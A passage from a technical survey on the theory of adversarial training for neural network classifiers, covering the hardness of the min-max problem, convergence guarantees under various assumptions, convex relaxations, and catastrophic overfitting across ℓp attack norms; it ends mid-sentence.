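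In the small network from the previous example, a gradient step can also fail even when a better direction exists. Let the score be f(x) = b − 3|x − c|, where b and c are trainable, and start from b = 4 and c = 0. Then δ = 1 and δ = −1 both give the worst-case score of 1. The gradient of the score with respect to (b, c) is (1, 3) at δ = 1 and (1, −3) at δ = −1. A training step that uses only δ = 1 adds t to b and 3t to c. The score at δ = 1 rises by 10t, but the score at δ = −1 falls by 8t. The robust loss therefore rises for every positive t, although raising b alone would have lowered it.

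The tie in this one-dimensional example does not depend on p, unlike the ties of a linear classifier, because every ℓp budget in one dimension is the same interval. Under any norm, a network can have equally harmful perturbations in quite different parts of the budget.

Mądry and colleagues argued that ReLU kinks matter little because training is unlikely to hit them exactly. That argument is weaker for ties, because training tends to reduce the loss at the current worst change until another change becomes equally bad. Even near a tie, the gradient is valid only for short steps. If c is slightly above 0 in the example, δ = −1 is the only worst-case change, yet the step still raises the robust loss once t exceeds 0.75c.

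Measurements on networks are consistent with this picture. Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, plot the distances between the changes that an attack finds for the same image from different starting points. The distances stay well above zero, while the losses cluster around a value far above the loss on the unaltered image. The losses are not exactly equal, but near-ties are enough to make a training step overshoot.

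### Why this is harmless only for convex losses

The loss of the network b − 3|x − c| is convex in (b, c), so training recovers from the bad step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers the robust score from 1 to 0.785. The next step uses δ = −1, which is now the only worst-case change, and raises it to 1.018. As in the proof for linear classifiers, a short enough step moves the weights closer to better weights even when it raises the loss.

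Without convexity in the weights, a step can move away from the best weights, so the proof based on distance to them fails. The usual proof for non-convex training also fails, because it relies on each step lowering the loss, and a step may not do so when several attacks tie for the highest loss. Guaranteeing that training reaches even a stationary point requires extra assumptions.

Training can also fail when the attack doesn't find the worst case. Liang and colleagues point out that Danskin's theorem requires at least one optimal inner solution, and that a suboptimal one can give a zero gradient, which stops training. Mądry and colleagues had argued that a local maximum is still useful because it is the global maximum over some smaller part of the budget, and the training step lowers the loss at that change. This is reasonable for a single step, but the smaller part can differ at the next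 step, so successive steps may reduce different functions without lowering the robust loss.

### Combining several attacks

Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which uses several attacks on the same input. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, DDi approximates the direction of steepest descent by finding the best weighted average of the loss gradients at those attacks. In the example, equal weights on (1, 3) and (1, −3) give (1, 0), so the step changes only b and raises the score at both δ = 1 and δ = −1. The method accounts only for attacks it has found, and finding several multiplies the computation needed for each step.

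Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. They used networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using averages over the current batch. On networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and they acknowledge that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher accepts in lecture slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The counterexample therefore removes a justification for adversarial training but does not identify a common cause of its failures.

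### Cross-entropy and classification errors

An attack that exactly maximises the cross-entropy loss can still fail to cause an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, shown here with ten classes. Suppose one change to the input gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first change because its loss is 2.21, compared with 0.71 for the second, even though only the second causes an error.

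Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such changes does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. This is too strong if training achieves a low robust loss, because the loss on every misclassified example is at least ln 2. An attack can therefore make the model misclassify at most a share R(θ)/ln 2 of the examples. This bound gives little reassurance on CIFAR-10, where attacks still fool robust networks on a large share of test images.

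Their alternative lets the two players optimise different quantities. For each wrong class, the adversary finds the change δ that maximises that class's logit minus the correct one, then keeps the δ with the largest difference. The learner still minimises cross-entropy on the input changed by that δ. Each difference is linear in δ inside a linear region of the network, which removes the upward curvature but leaves the kinks between regions. Since the players no longer share an objective, theorems about min-max problems do not apply directly here.

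Cevher's lecture slides report that, on CIFAR-10, ordinary training against ten-step PGD peaked at 46.7% accuracy under the same attack but fell to 39.9% by the end. Training with the new adversary peaked at 45.7% and ended at 45.4%. Under the stronger APGD attack, the final accuracies were 42.6% and 44.1%, respectively. The best accuracies under APGD were almost identical, so the new objective mainly prevented a late decline.

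### Hardness of the inner problem

Computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for all such networks unless P = NP. For ℓ∞, there is a short proof that starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "A or not B or C", is true.

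Each variable in the formula has one input coordinate x_i, which is ½ in the unaltered input. The ℓ∞ radius is also ½, so the adversary can choose any value from 0 to 1. For each clause, the network computes the smaller of 1 and the sum of the clause's terms, where "B" contributes x_B and "not B" contributes 1 − x_B. For each variable, it computes the smaller of x_i and 1 − x_i, which is zero only if x_i is 0 or 1. Each of these quantities takes one ReLU unit and some linear terms. The wrong class's lead over the right one is the sum of the clause values minus the sum of the variable values. With m clauses, the adversary can raise this lead to m exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

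Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the size of the smallest successful ℓ1 attack on a ReLU network to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons.

### Hardness of the min-max problem

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) proved in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* that, for general smooth objectives that are neither convex nor concave, deciding whether even an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard. They also studied a local version, in which neither player can gain more than a tolerance τ by moving a distance of at most r. If r is below √(2τ/Λ), where Λ bounds how fast the gradient changes, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete.

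PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though it may be hard to find. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest members. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a lower bound that needs no unproven assumption. Any algorithm that uses only values and gradients of the objective needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of the dimension, 1/τ and the limits on the objective's slope and curvature. For minimisation alone, a number of queries proportional to Λ/τ is enough to find an approximate local minimum.

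These hardness results do not apply directly to adversarial training because they use coupled constraints, where the choices open to one player depend on what the other has chosen. In adversarial training, the attacker's budget does not depend on the model's weights. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that coupling can make a problem hard by itself. If the two players have different coupled constraints, the problem is PPAD-hard even for bilinear objectives, which are convex-concave and easy to solve when the constraints are separate.

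Bernasconi and Castiglioni settled the uncoupled case in 2026. They proved that the local problem is PPAD-hard when each player chooses independently from a cube [0, 1]^d and a solution must keep each player's Frank-Wolfe gap to at most τ. This holds even if 1/τ and the bounds on the objective's size, slope and curvature grow only polynomially with d. A cube is an ℓ∞ ball, so these constraints match those of adversarial training with bounded weights and an ℓ∞ adversary.

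Earlier proofs started from a problem whose solutions are hard to find and used coupled constraints to force the two players to choose nearly equal points, x ≈ y, which kept an unwanted term in the gradient small. Without these constraints, when one player tries to stay close, the other has a reason to move away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni therefore use many copies of each variable and add M_i‖x_i − y_i‖² for the i-th copy, with M_i ranging from negative to positive values. The unwanted term grows only logarithmically with the number of copies, so M_i nearly cancels it for some copies. Any approximate solution then solves one of two problems already known to be PPAD-hard.

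They relate the result to the tendency of gradient descent-ascent to cycle. Gradient descent reduces the loss as it proceeds, but descent-ascent in general has no quantity that decreases in this way. For adversarial training, the robust loss R(θ) could be that quantity, but evaluating it requires computing the inner maximum.

The theorem still has two limitations. Its objective is an arbitrary smooth function, which need not be the loss of any network on any dataset. The construction also needs at least 2^64 copies of each variable, which is polynomial in the problem size but far more than occurs in training.

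A local solution can also differ from a robust optimum. For the loss (θ − δ)² with both variables between −1 and 1, every point with θ = δ satisfies the first-order conditions, since both gradients are zero. One such point is θ = δ = 1, but the robust loss at θ = 1 is 4, compared with 1 at the robust optimum θ = 0. An algorithm that finds local solutions quickly could therefore return a poor classifier, and another algorithm could find a good classifier without solving the local problem.

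A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in most instances. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, the training loss under PGD attack fell steadily on both MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. This shows that the networks improved against the attacks used in training, but their robust loss did not necessarily fall.

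## What can be proved about adversarial training of neural networks?

Proofs about adversarially trained networks avoid these obstacles by adding assumptions or changing the loss. Some assume that the loss is concave in the input, that the network is extremely wide, or that the data have a simple structure. Others replace the robust loss with an upper bound that is easier to compute. Few of these results guarantee a robust optimum, and several apply only to the attack used in training.

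### Assuming strong concavity

Wang and colleagues, who introduced the FOSC gap for measuring attacks, also proved a convergence theorem for adversarial training. They assume that for every θ, the loss on each example is strongly concave in δ over the whole budget, curving downward by at least μ in every direction.

Under this assumption, each example has only one worst-case change δ*, so the robust loss R has an ordinary gradient. The worst-case change also moves gradually during training. Let M bound how fast the input gradient changes with θ. When θ moves a distance r, the input gradient at the old δ* shifts by at most Mr, and strong concavity then keeps the new δ* within Mr/μ of the old one.

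M also bounds how fast the gradient with respect to θ changes as the input moves. If K bounds how fast that gradient changes as θ moves, the gradient of R changes at a rate of at most

S = K + M²/μ.

R is therefore smooth, and the standard proof for non-convex minimisation applies.

Strong concavity also limits the damage from an imperfect attack. Suppose an attack returns a change δ̂ with a gap of at most τ, and let g be the input gradient there. Then

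μ‖δ̂ − δ*‖_2² ≤ g·(δ* − δ̂) ≤ τ.

The attack is within √(τ/μ) of the worst case, so the training gradient is wrong by at most M√(τ/μ). The theorem of Wang and colleagues combines this error with the noise from using small batches. With a suitable step size, after T steps the average expected value of ‖∇R(θ_t)‖_2² is at most

4σ√(SΔ/T) + 2M²τ/μ.

Here σ² bounds the variance of the batch gradient, and Δ is the difference between the initial robust loss and its lowest value. The first term bounds a squared gradient, so halving the gradient bound takes 16 times as many steps. The second term is a floor that longer training cannot lower. With M = μ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the bound on the gradient norm never falls below about 0.45.

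Wang and colleagues state the theorem for ℓ∞ and note that it extends to other norms. The norm affects how large μ can be, because a μ-strongly concave loss must vary by at least μD²/8 across a budget of Euclidean diameter D. If a loss varies by the same amount across both of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the largest possible μ is about 12 times smaller under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, so the lowest possible floor is about 12 times higher.

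The theorem's main weakness is its assumption, because cross-entropy on a ReLU network is convex in the input within each linear region. The theorem also requires every attack to reach a gap of τ, but the training algorithm stops each attack after ten steps whether or not it has. Even with the method that tightens the gap during training, only about 40% of late attacks on CIFAR-10 had gaps below 0.1.

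### Charging the adversary for distance

Wang and colleagues justify strong concavity by citing Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. That work obtains it by changing the problem. The adversary has no fixed budget and instead pays for the distance it moves each input. For an ℓ2 cost, it maximises

L(θ, x + δ, y) − (λ/2)‖δ‖_2²,

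where λ is the price. If the input gradient of the loss changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, this penalised loss is strongly concave whenever λ exceeds Λ. For example, the loss δ + δ² is convex, but with λ = 3 the adversary maximises δ − δ²/2, which has a single peak at δ = 1. Raising the price to 12 moves the peak to δ = 0.1. The justification therefore does not carry over to a hard budget, where there is no penalty to bend the loss downward.

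Averaged over the data, the penalised problem is equivalent to letting the adversary choose a new data distribution to maximise the average loss minus λ times the Wasserstein distance from the original distribution. This distance is the smallest average amount of movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary can move vulnerable examples further than the rest. Each penalised solution δ* is a worst case within the ℓ2 ball of radius ‖δ*‖₂, because any change that is no longer than δ* but has a higher loss would also have a higher penalised loss.

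Sinha and colleagues prove nearly the same bound as Wang and colleagues, with λ − Λ in place of μ and the gradient of the penalised loss in place of ∇R. If the loss is also convex in θ, training approaches the optimum of the penalised problem at a rate of 1/√T. The attack converges quickly because gradient ascent on a smooth, strongly concave function reduces the error by a constant factor at each step. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is similar to other adversarial training methods.

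The penalised loss also bounds the robust loss for a fixed ℓ2 budget:

R(θ) ≤ average penalised loss + λε²/2.

For an ℓ∞ budget, ε² in the bound becomes dε², because a change within that budget can have Euclidean length ε√d. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the added term is 0.125λ for ℓ2 and 1.51λ for ℓ∞. With λ = 1, the ℓ∞ term alone exceeds ln 2, so the bound cannot show that every training image resists the attack. A smaller λ would reduce the term, but λ must stay above Λ, which may be large for a deep network. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness.

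Using another norm for the cost is difficult for the same reasons that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks are unstable. The squared ℓ∞ norm of (1, t) is 1 for every t between −1 and 1, so it adds no curvature in that direction. The squared ℓ1 norm is likewise flat along each face of its ball. The squared ℓp norm is strongly convex, as the proof requires, only for 1 < p ≤ 2. The network must also use smooth units, such as exponential linear units, instead of ReLUs.

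### Reusing gradients within an attack

A ten-step PGD attack needs ten backward passes through the network. You Only Propagate Once (YOPO) is a faster method that relies on the input change entering only the first layer directly. It computes the gradient through the later layers, holds it fixed, and updates the input several times, recomputing only the first layer's contribution each time. YOPO-m-n makes m full backward passes, with n input updates after each one.

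In *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020), Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues analyse YOPO by treating the layers as time steps of a controlled system. They assume strong concavity and smooth activations and again bound the average squared gradient of the robust loss. Besides a term that falls like 1/√T, their bound contains an attack error of the form

a(1 − μ/Λ)^(mn+1) + b(n − 1)²,

where a and b do not depend on m or n. The first part falls as the attack makes more updates. The second grows because the frozen gradient becomes outdated.

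With μ/Λ = 0.1 and five full passes, raising n from 1 to 4 reduces the factor multiplying a from 0.53 to 0.11. Raising n from 4 to 10 reduces the factor to 0.005 but increases (n − 1)² from 9 to 81, so more updates per pass can make training worse. Seidman and colleagues found this pattern on handwritten digits with 5 and 10 full passes, where robust accuracy dropped quickly once n passed a certain point.

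The bound does not predict where that point lies. It contains a constant C that grows exponentially with depth and appears squared in b. If each of five layers can double distances, C is about 1.3 million.

The proof also assumes that the input gradient shrinks to zero as the attack approaches the maximum. This can fail when the worst-case change lies on the boundary of the budget, as it usually does. For the loss δ − δ²/4 with δ between −1 and 1, the maximum is at δ = 1, where the slope is still 0.5. The FOSC gap avoids this problem because it is zero at such a point.

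### Faster rates for concave inner problems

If the loss is concave in δ but not strongly concave, the robust loss can have kinks. Its gradient may then stay large close to a minimum, so researchers measure progress by the gradient of a smoothed version called the Moreau envelope. For |w|, one such envelope is the minimum of |u| + (u − w)² over u. At w = 0.01, |w| has slope 1, but its envelope has slope 0.02, which is small because the minimum is close. Game stationarity is a different target that requires both players' first-order conditions to hold approximately.

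*A Single-Loop Method with Optimal Leading-Order Oracle Complexity* gives convergence rates for both targets. Its algorithm updates both players together instead of solving the inner problem to a set accuracy before each update. The table lists the number of gradient evaluations it needs to reach a tolerance τ, omitting most constants.

| Inner problem | Target | Gradient evaluations | Increase for a tolerance ten times smaller |
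|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | Small envelope gradient | τ^(−3) | 1,000 times |
| Concave | Game stationarity | τ^(−5/2) | about 316 times |
| Strongly concave | Either | √(Λ/μ)·τ^(−2) | 100 times |

In the last row, Λ bounds how fast the gradient changes in both players' variables together. In the first row's setting, the known bound for simple gradient descent-ascent with two step sizes grows like τ^(−6), so making τ ten times smaller increases it a millionfold. The paper also proves lower bounds of the same order for a broad class of first-order methods. In the concave case, the attack norm affects the bounds through the diameter D of the adversary's set. The first bound is proportional to D and the second to √D. For a single image at the usual radii, switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ multiplies the first bound by about 3.5 and the second by about 1.9 if the other constants stay the same.

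In the paper's digit experiment, the adversary only chooses weights for ten fixed candidates per image. The objective is linear in these weights for any network, so the inner problem is concave. Covering every corner of a CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ ball would take 2^3072 candidates, so the method cannot represent the usual budget exactly. The experiment's ReLU network also violates the smoothness assumption, although all eight algorithms tested reached the target tolerance.

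### Very wide networks

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, need no concavity in the input. They use the fact that a very wide network can change its outputs substantially while each weight barely moves. Consider a two-layer network with m hidden units,

f(W, x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r s(w_r·x),

where each output weight a_r is fixed at 1 or −1, s is a smooth activation function, and the input has length 1. Suppose training moves all the hidden weights together by a Euclidean distance of at most Q. The linear part of the change in f can be of order Q, whatever the width. If the second derivative of s is at most 1 in size, Taylor's theorem limits the rest of the change to

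Q²/(2√m).

With Q = 10, this error is at most 0.5 for 10,000 units and 0.005 for 100 million. In the wider network, a typical unit's weight vector moves only about 0.001. The network is then almost linear in W along the whole training path, though it can remain highly non-linear in x. The loss is convex in the network's output, so for each fixed input it is almost convex in W.

Near-convexity revives the distance argument for linear models. Let x_t′ be the altered input at step t, W_t the current weights, g_t the gradient of the loss at that input, and W* the weights with the lowest robust loss within distance Q of the start. For a single example,

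L(W_t, x_t′) − L(W*, x_t′) ≤ g_t·(W_t − W*) + a small error.

The subgradient calculation shows that the right-hand side is small on average. The loss of W* at x_t′ cannot exceed its robust loss, because x_t′ is one of the inputs the adversary can choose. The average loss under the training attack is therefore at most slightly above the lowest robust loss near the starting weights.

This proof allows any attack, even one that changes abruptly as the weights change, but its conclusion applies only to the loss under that attack. If the attack leaves every input unchanged, the theorem describes ordinary training. A network could withstand FGSM but fail completely against PGD without contradicting the theorem. The result bounds the robust loss only if the attack finds the worst-case perturbation.

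Gao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for deep ReLU networks, using a projection to keep the weights near their starting values. With H hidden layers, the required width is of order Q⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ or d², whichever is larger. For Q = 1, H = 3, τ = 0.1 and constants of 1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁴ units per layer. The inputs and their altered versions must all have length 1, but the set of allowed changes can otherwise have any shape, so p does not appear explicitly in the theorem.

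The norm still matters, because it affects how far the weights must move to fit every allowed change to the inputs. Gao and colleagues show that a robust two-layer network exists near the initial weights if the network's neural tangent kernel can represent a robust classifier. This kernel describes the functions that the linearised network can learn in the limit of infinite width. But the distance Q that the weights must move may grow exponentially with the input dimension, and the two-layer theorem needs a width of order Q⁴/τ².

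*Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) replaced this exponential requirement with a polynomial one for two-layer ReLU networks with well-separated training inputs. The proof shows that such networks can approximate a step function while their weights stay close to their starting values.

A simple construction shows why step functions help under ℓ2 attack. If two inputs of length 1 are a distance r apart, their dot product is 1 − r²/2. Suppose the training inputs are at least 1 apart and the attack radius is 0.25. An altered input, also of length 1, then has a dot product of at least 0.97 with its own original and at most 0.72 with any other training input. For each training input, a step function with its threshold at 0.85 can therefore detect whether an altered input came from it. Multiplying each step function by its training input's label and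 adding the results gives a robust classifier. Each step function depends on a single dot product, so there is no need to approximate an arbitrary function of d variables.

Robust fitting also requires more capacity than ordinary fitting. Gao and colleagues prove that a class of classifiers that can robustly fit every labelling of any N well-separated examples under ℓ2 must have a VC dimension of at least order Nd. (The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way.) Ordinary fitting is possible with a VC dimension of order N ln N. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, these quantities are about 154 million and 540,000, ignoring constant factors. Real labels are far from arbitrary, so a particular dataset may need much less.

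### Linearly separable data

Strong assumptions about the data can remove the need for wide networks. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) gives iteration counts for both the attack and the training of two-layer networks on linearly separable data. The results hold for any width and any starting weights.

The guarantee for the attack relies on reflecting the loss. Let z be the signed score, positive when the network is right. An ordinary attack maximises ln(1 + e^(−z)), while the reflected attack maximises −ln(1 + e^z). Both objectives increase as z falls, but at z = 5 the slope of the ordinary loss is about 0.007 in size, compared with 0.993 for the reflected loss. A plain gradient attack on the ordinary loss therefore starts with steps about 150 times smaller, just when the example is hardest to attack. The slope of the reflected loss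 becomes small only after the network has made a mistake. Normalised and sign-based PGD steps ignore the size of the slope, so in binary classification the reflection matters mainly for plain gradient steps.

Adapting the perceptron proof shows why width need not matter in the outer loop. The network has leaky ReLU units, whose slope is 1 for positive inputs and α for negative ones, with α between 0 and 1, and fixed output weights a_r whose squares sum to 1. The assumptions are that some linear classifier v of length 1 has a robust margin of γ and that every altered input has length at most B.

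Each training step of size η moves the hidden weights at least ηαγs along the direction whose r-th block is a_r v. Here s is the average of 1/(1 + e^z) over the attacked examples. The same step adds at most 0.56η + η²B² to the squared length of the weights. Movement in one direction cannot exceed total length, and s is at least half the share of attacked examples that the network gets wrong. Starting from zero weights, that share, averaged over T steps, is therefore at most

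(2/(αγ))·√((0.56/η + B²)/T).

With α = 0.5, γ = 0.2 and η = B = 1, the bound is 25/√T, which falls to 5% after 250,000 steps. The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. The attack norm affects the bound through γ and B, as it did for linear classifiers.

This argument also covers only the attack used in training, so a separate guarantee for the inner loop is valuable. The argument's larger limitation is that a linear classifier could already solve the problem, and therefore the result does not explain what the hidden layer adds.

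### Data built from hidden features

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study data for which the hidden layer matters. Each input combines a few active features from a large set, plus noise. For two-layer ReLU networks, they prove that ordinary training produces a classifier that attacks of a small radius can fool, while adversarial training produces one that withstands every attack of that radius. The result covers both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

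They trace the weakness to small, dense mixtures of features in the hidden weights. Suppose there are 10,000 features and a hidden unit has weight 1 on the first and weights of ±0.02 on all the others. An input with ten active features of size 1, including the first, produces a response of about 1, which the small weights usually shift by only about 0.06. Because the shift is so small, ordinary training does little to remove the mixture.

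An adversary can exploit all the small weights at once. The weight vector has an ℓ2 norm of 2.24 and an ℓ1 norm of about 201, so an ℓ2 change of radius 0.5 can lower the response by 1.12, and an ℓ∞ change of radius 0.005 can lower it by about 1. Either change is enough to cancel the response. If training removes the mixture, the same attacks lower the response by only 0.5 and 0.005. Adversarial training has this purifying effect because the mixture, which is harmless on clean inputs, causes errors on attacked ones.

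Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's neural tangent kernel are not robust to attacks of this radius on the data they study. This is consistent with the theorems for very wide networks, which concern fitting a training set. But it suggests that a network whose weights barely change during training may fail to learn features it needs to be robust on new data.

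In their model, training against even a one-step attack gives robustness to every allowed change. FGSM training fails on CIFAR-10, so the model leaves out something important about real images or deep networks.

### Convex training for one hidden layer

Another approach replaces the robust training problem with a convex one. On a fixed set of training inputs, a ReLU unit is active on some and inactive on the rest. If we fix this pattern, the unit's output is linear in its weights. Training a network with one hidden layer then becomes a convex problem that assigns a separate weight vector to each possible pattern. The number of patterns can be enormous, but sampling some of them gives an approximation.

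Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, extend this idea to adversarial training. They require each unit to keep its pattern under every allowed change. For a unit with weights v, this means

v·x_i ≥ ε‖v‖_q if it is active on example i, and v·x_i ≤ −ε‖v‖_q if it is inactive.

The network is then linear in the input throughout each budget. If u_i is the sum of the active units' weights on example i, each multiplied by its output weight, the worst-case hinge loss is

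max(0, 1 − y_i(u_i·x_i) + ε‖u_i‖_q).

Both the constraints and the loss are convex, for every p from 1 to ∞.

The formula gives the exact robust loss of the network that this method returns. The minimum is only an upper bound on the best robust loss, because the method excludes networks with units that an attack within the budget can switch on or off. The bound is exact if some network with the best robust loss has no such unit.

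|v·x_i|/‖v‖_q is the ℓp distance from x_i to the boundary where the unit switches, so every unit's boundary must stay at least ε away from every training input. For example, if a unit with a bias takes one-dimensional inputs and the training points are at 0 and 2, an ε of 0.5 lets the boundary lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. If ε is above 1, no boundary fits between the points. In a large image dataset, it may be hard to find a boundary that separates some examples from others and stays at least ε away from all of them.

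### An outer bound for deep networks

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, bound the robust loss of deep ReLU networks. They compute lower and upper limits on each unit's input over all perturbations within the budget. In the first layer, these limits are the unaltered value ± ε‖w‖_q. For units whose limits have opposite signs, they replace the graph of the ReLU with a triangle that contains it. Letting the adversary choose any point in the triangle makes its problem a linear program. Any feasible solution to the dual program gives an upper bound on the robust loss, and a network similar to the one used for backpropagation can compute this bound.

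The triangles give the adversary options that no real input provides. Consider

f(x) = 0.1 + max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5),

with a correct label of +1, x = 0 and a radius of 1. The lowest true score is 0.1, so no allowed change causes an error. At x = 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, but its triangle allows values up to 0.25. The relaxed score can therefore fall to −0.15. The true robust logistic loss is 0.644 and the bound is 0.771, which is above ln 2 and cannot certify the example.

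The relaxation is exact if no unit's input can change sign within the budget, because no triangles are needed. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-unit network from the previous section, every unit's input can change sign, yet the triangles still give the correct lowest score of −1.

The adversary's relaxed problem is convex, but the bound is still a non-convex function of the network's weights, so training is not guaranteed to reach its minimum. The bound still provides a robustness certificate for any network that training produces. On handwritten digits, Wong and Kolter trained a network whose test error was provably below 5.8% under any attack within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

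### The direction of the weights

When a network can fit all the attacked examples, its weights may grow without bound, as they do for a linear classifier. In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lv and Zhu (2022) analyse the direction in which the weights grow. They study homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c > 0 multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks without biases have this property.

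The attack must also produce the same altered input when the parameters θ are scaled to cθ, with c > 0. FGSM and normalised ℓ2 steps meet this condition because the scaling only multiplies the input gradient by a positive number, which changes neither its signs nor its direction. The score on the attacked example is then homogeneous too, so proofs about ordinary training can be adapted. Lv and Zhu prove that under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions of one-step attacks and PGD, training with infinitesimal steps approaches a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin on attacked examples. For deep linear networks, the limit is the ordinary max-margin classifier, which matches the result for linear classifiers under ℓ2 attack.

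For a non-linear network, a direction can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin. The margin is also measured on the examples that the chosen attack finds, which may not be the worst ones.

Convergence can be extremely slow. The 1/ln t rate for the robust margin in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* applies even to a network with two neurons. At this rate, halving the margin's shortfall requires squaring the number of steps. If the constant is 1, reaching a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps, and 0.05 takes about 485 million.

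### Results by norm

| Attack norm | Source | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, as a cost | Sinha and colleagues | Smooth loss and a high enough price | Small gradient of the penalised loss, up to an attack error |
| ℓ2 | Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network of polynomial width, separated data | Low training loss under attack |
| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Allen-Zhu and Li | Inputs built from a few hidden features | Robustness to every allowed change |
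| ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | Lv and Zhu | Homogeneous network that fits the attacked examples | Direction meets first-order conditions for the largest margin |
| ℓ∞, extends to other p | Wang and colleagues | Loss strongly concave in the input | Small gradient of the robust loss, up to an attack error |
| Any p | Seidman and colleagues | Strong concavity, smooth activations, worst case inside the budget | Small gradient of the robust loss, up to errors from the attack and frozen gradients |
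| Any p, inputs of length 1 | Gao and colleagues | Very wide network | Loss under the training attack close to or below the best robust loss near the start |
| Any p | Bai and colleagues | One hidden layer, no unit switches within a budget | Best robust loss among such networks, if the method includes every pattern |
| Any p, tested with ℓ∞ | Wong and Kolter | ReLU network | Upper bound on the robust loss, with no guarantee of minimising it |

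## What happens when deep networks are trained against different norms?

The proofs for networks restrict the loss, the width or the data, and none of them predicts a failure that is common in experiments. A network trained on one-step attacks can become steadily more robust for several epochs (passes through the training data), then abruptly lose nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Its accuracy under the one-step attack stays high throughout. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and the attack norm affects how easily it happens.

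### Catastrophic overfitting

A one-step attack such as FGSM checks the loss only at the end of its step. Suppose the loss rises by 4s(1 − s) when the input has moved a fraction s of the way along that step. The loss is higher by 1 at the halfway point but returns to its original value at s = 1, so FGSM training has no increase to correct. PGD takes shorter steps and can find the higher loss along the way.

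Wong, Rice and Kolter drew attention to the problem in 2020, when they revived one-step training as a faster alternative to PGD. Their version, RS-FGSM, moves each input to a random point within the allowed perturbation range before taking the step. With this change, the collapse still happens, but only at larger radii. When Mehouachi and Jabari used RS-FGSM to train WideResNet-28-10, a large network, on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 57.2% at a radius of 6/255 and 0.0% at 8/255.

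The same architecture collapsed when trained on one-step ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255 but remained stable when trained on one-step ℓ2 attacks of radius 32/255. Its input gradients grew during the collapse. The ℓ2 radius is only a quarter of the customary 0.5, however, so the experiment compares a full-strength ℓ∞ attack with a weak ℓ2 one.

### How the failure varies with p

Mehouachi and Jabari studied the cases in between by training networks on the one-step worst-case change for various p from 2 upwards, a method they call ℓp-FGSM. They kept ε at 8/255 for every p and tested against 50-step ℓ∞ PGD of the same radius. On CIFAR-10, training with p of 32 or more gave the best robustness at first but eventually collapsed. Smaller p prevented the collapse but lowered ℓ∞ robustness. The best compromise was p between about 16 and 32. Networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers,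 tolerated higher p, while those trained on CIFAR-100 were more sensitive to the choice. Accuracy under ℓ2 attack barely changed with p.

Lowering p at a fixed ε also makes the attack smaller, so these results do not isolate the effect of its shape. The average change per coordinate is at most ε·d^(−1/p), which for CIFAR-10 images is 6.2/255 at p = 32, 4.8/255 at p = 16 and 2.9/255 at p = 8. Ordinary ℓ∞ training also avoids the collapse at smaller radii. In one set of runs, FGSM-trained networks had 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. Some of the stability at low p may therefore come from the weaker attack. Matching the attacks by their effect on accuracy, as Duhme and colleagues did when they compared perturbation shapes, would separate the effect of shape from that of size.

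### Choosing p from the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari propose that the collapse occurs when an ℓ∞ attack meets a gradient concentrated in a few coordinates, because the FGSM step then points at a large angle to the gradient. In their runs, the gradient's effective number of coordinates, n = (‖g‖_1/‖g‖_2)², dropped sharply when the collapse began. This timing fits the hypothesis, but the collapse could also have caused the gradient to concentrate.

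Their adaptive method lowers p just enough to bring the attack closer to the gradient direction. For large finite p, where the dual exponent q is close to 1, the cosine of the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓp changes is approximately

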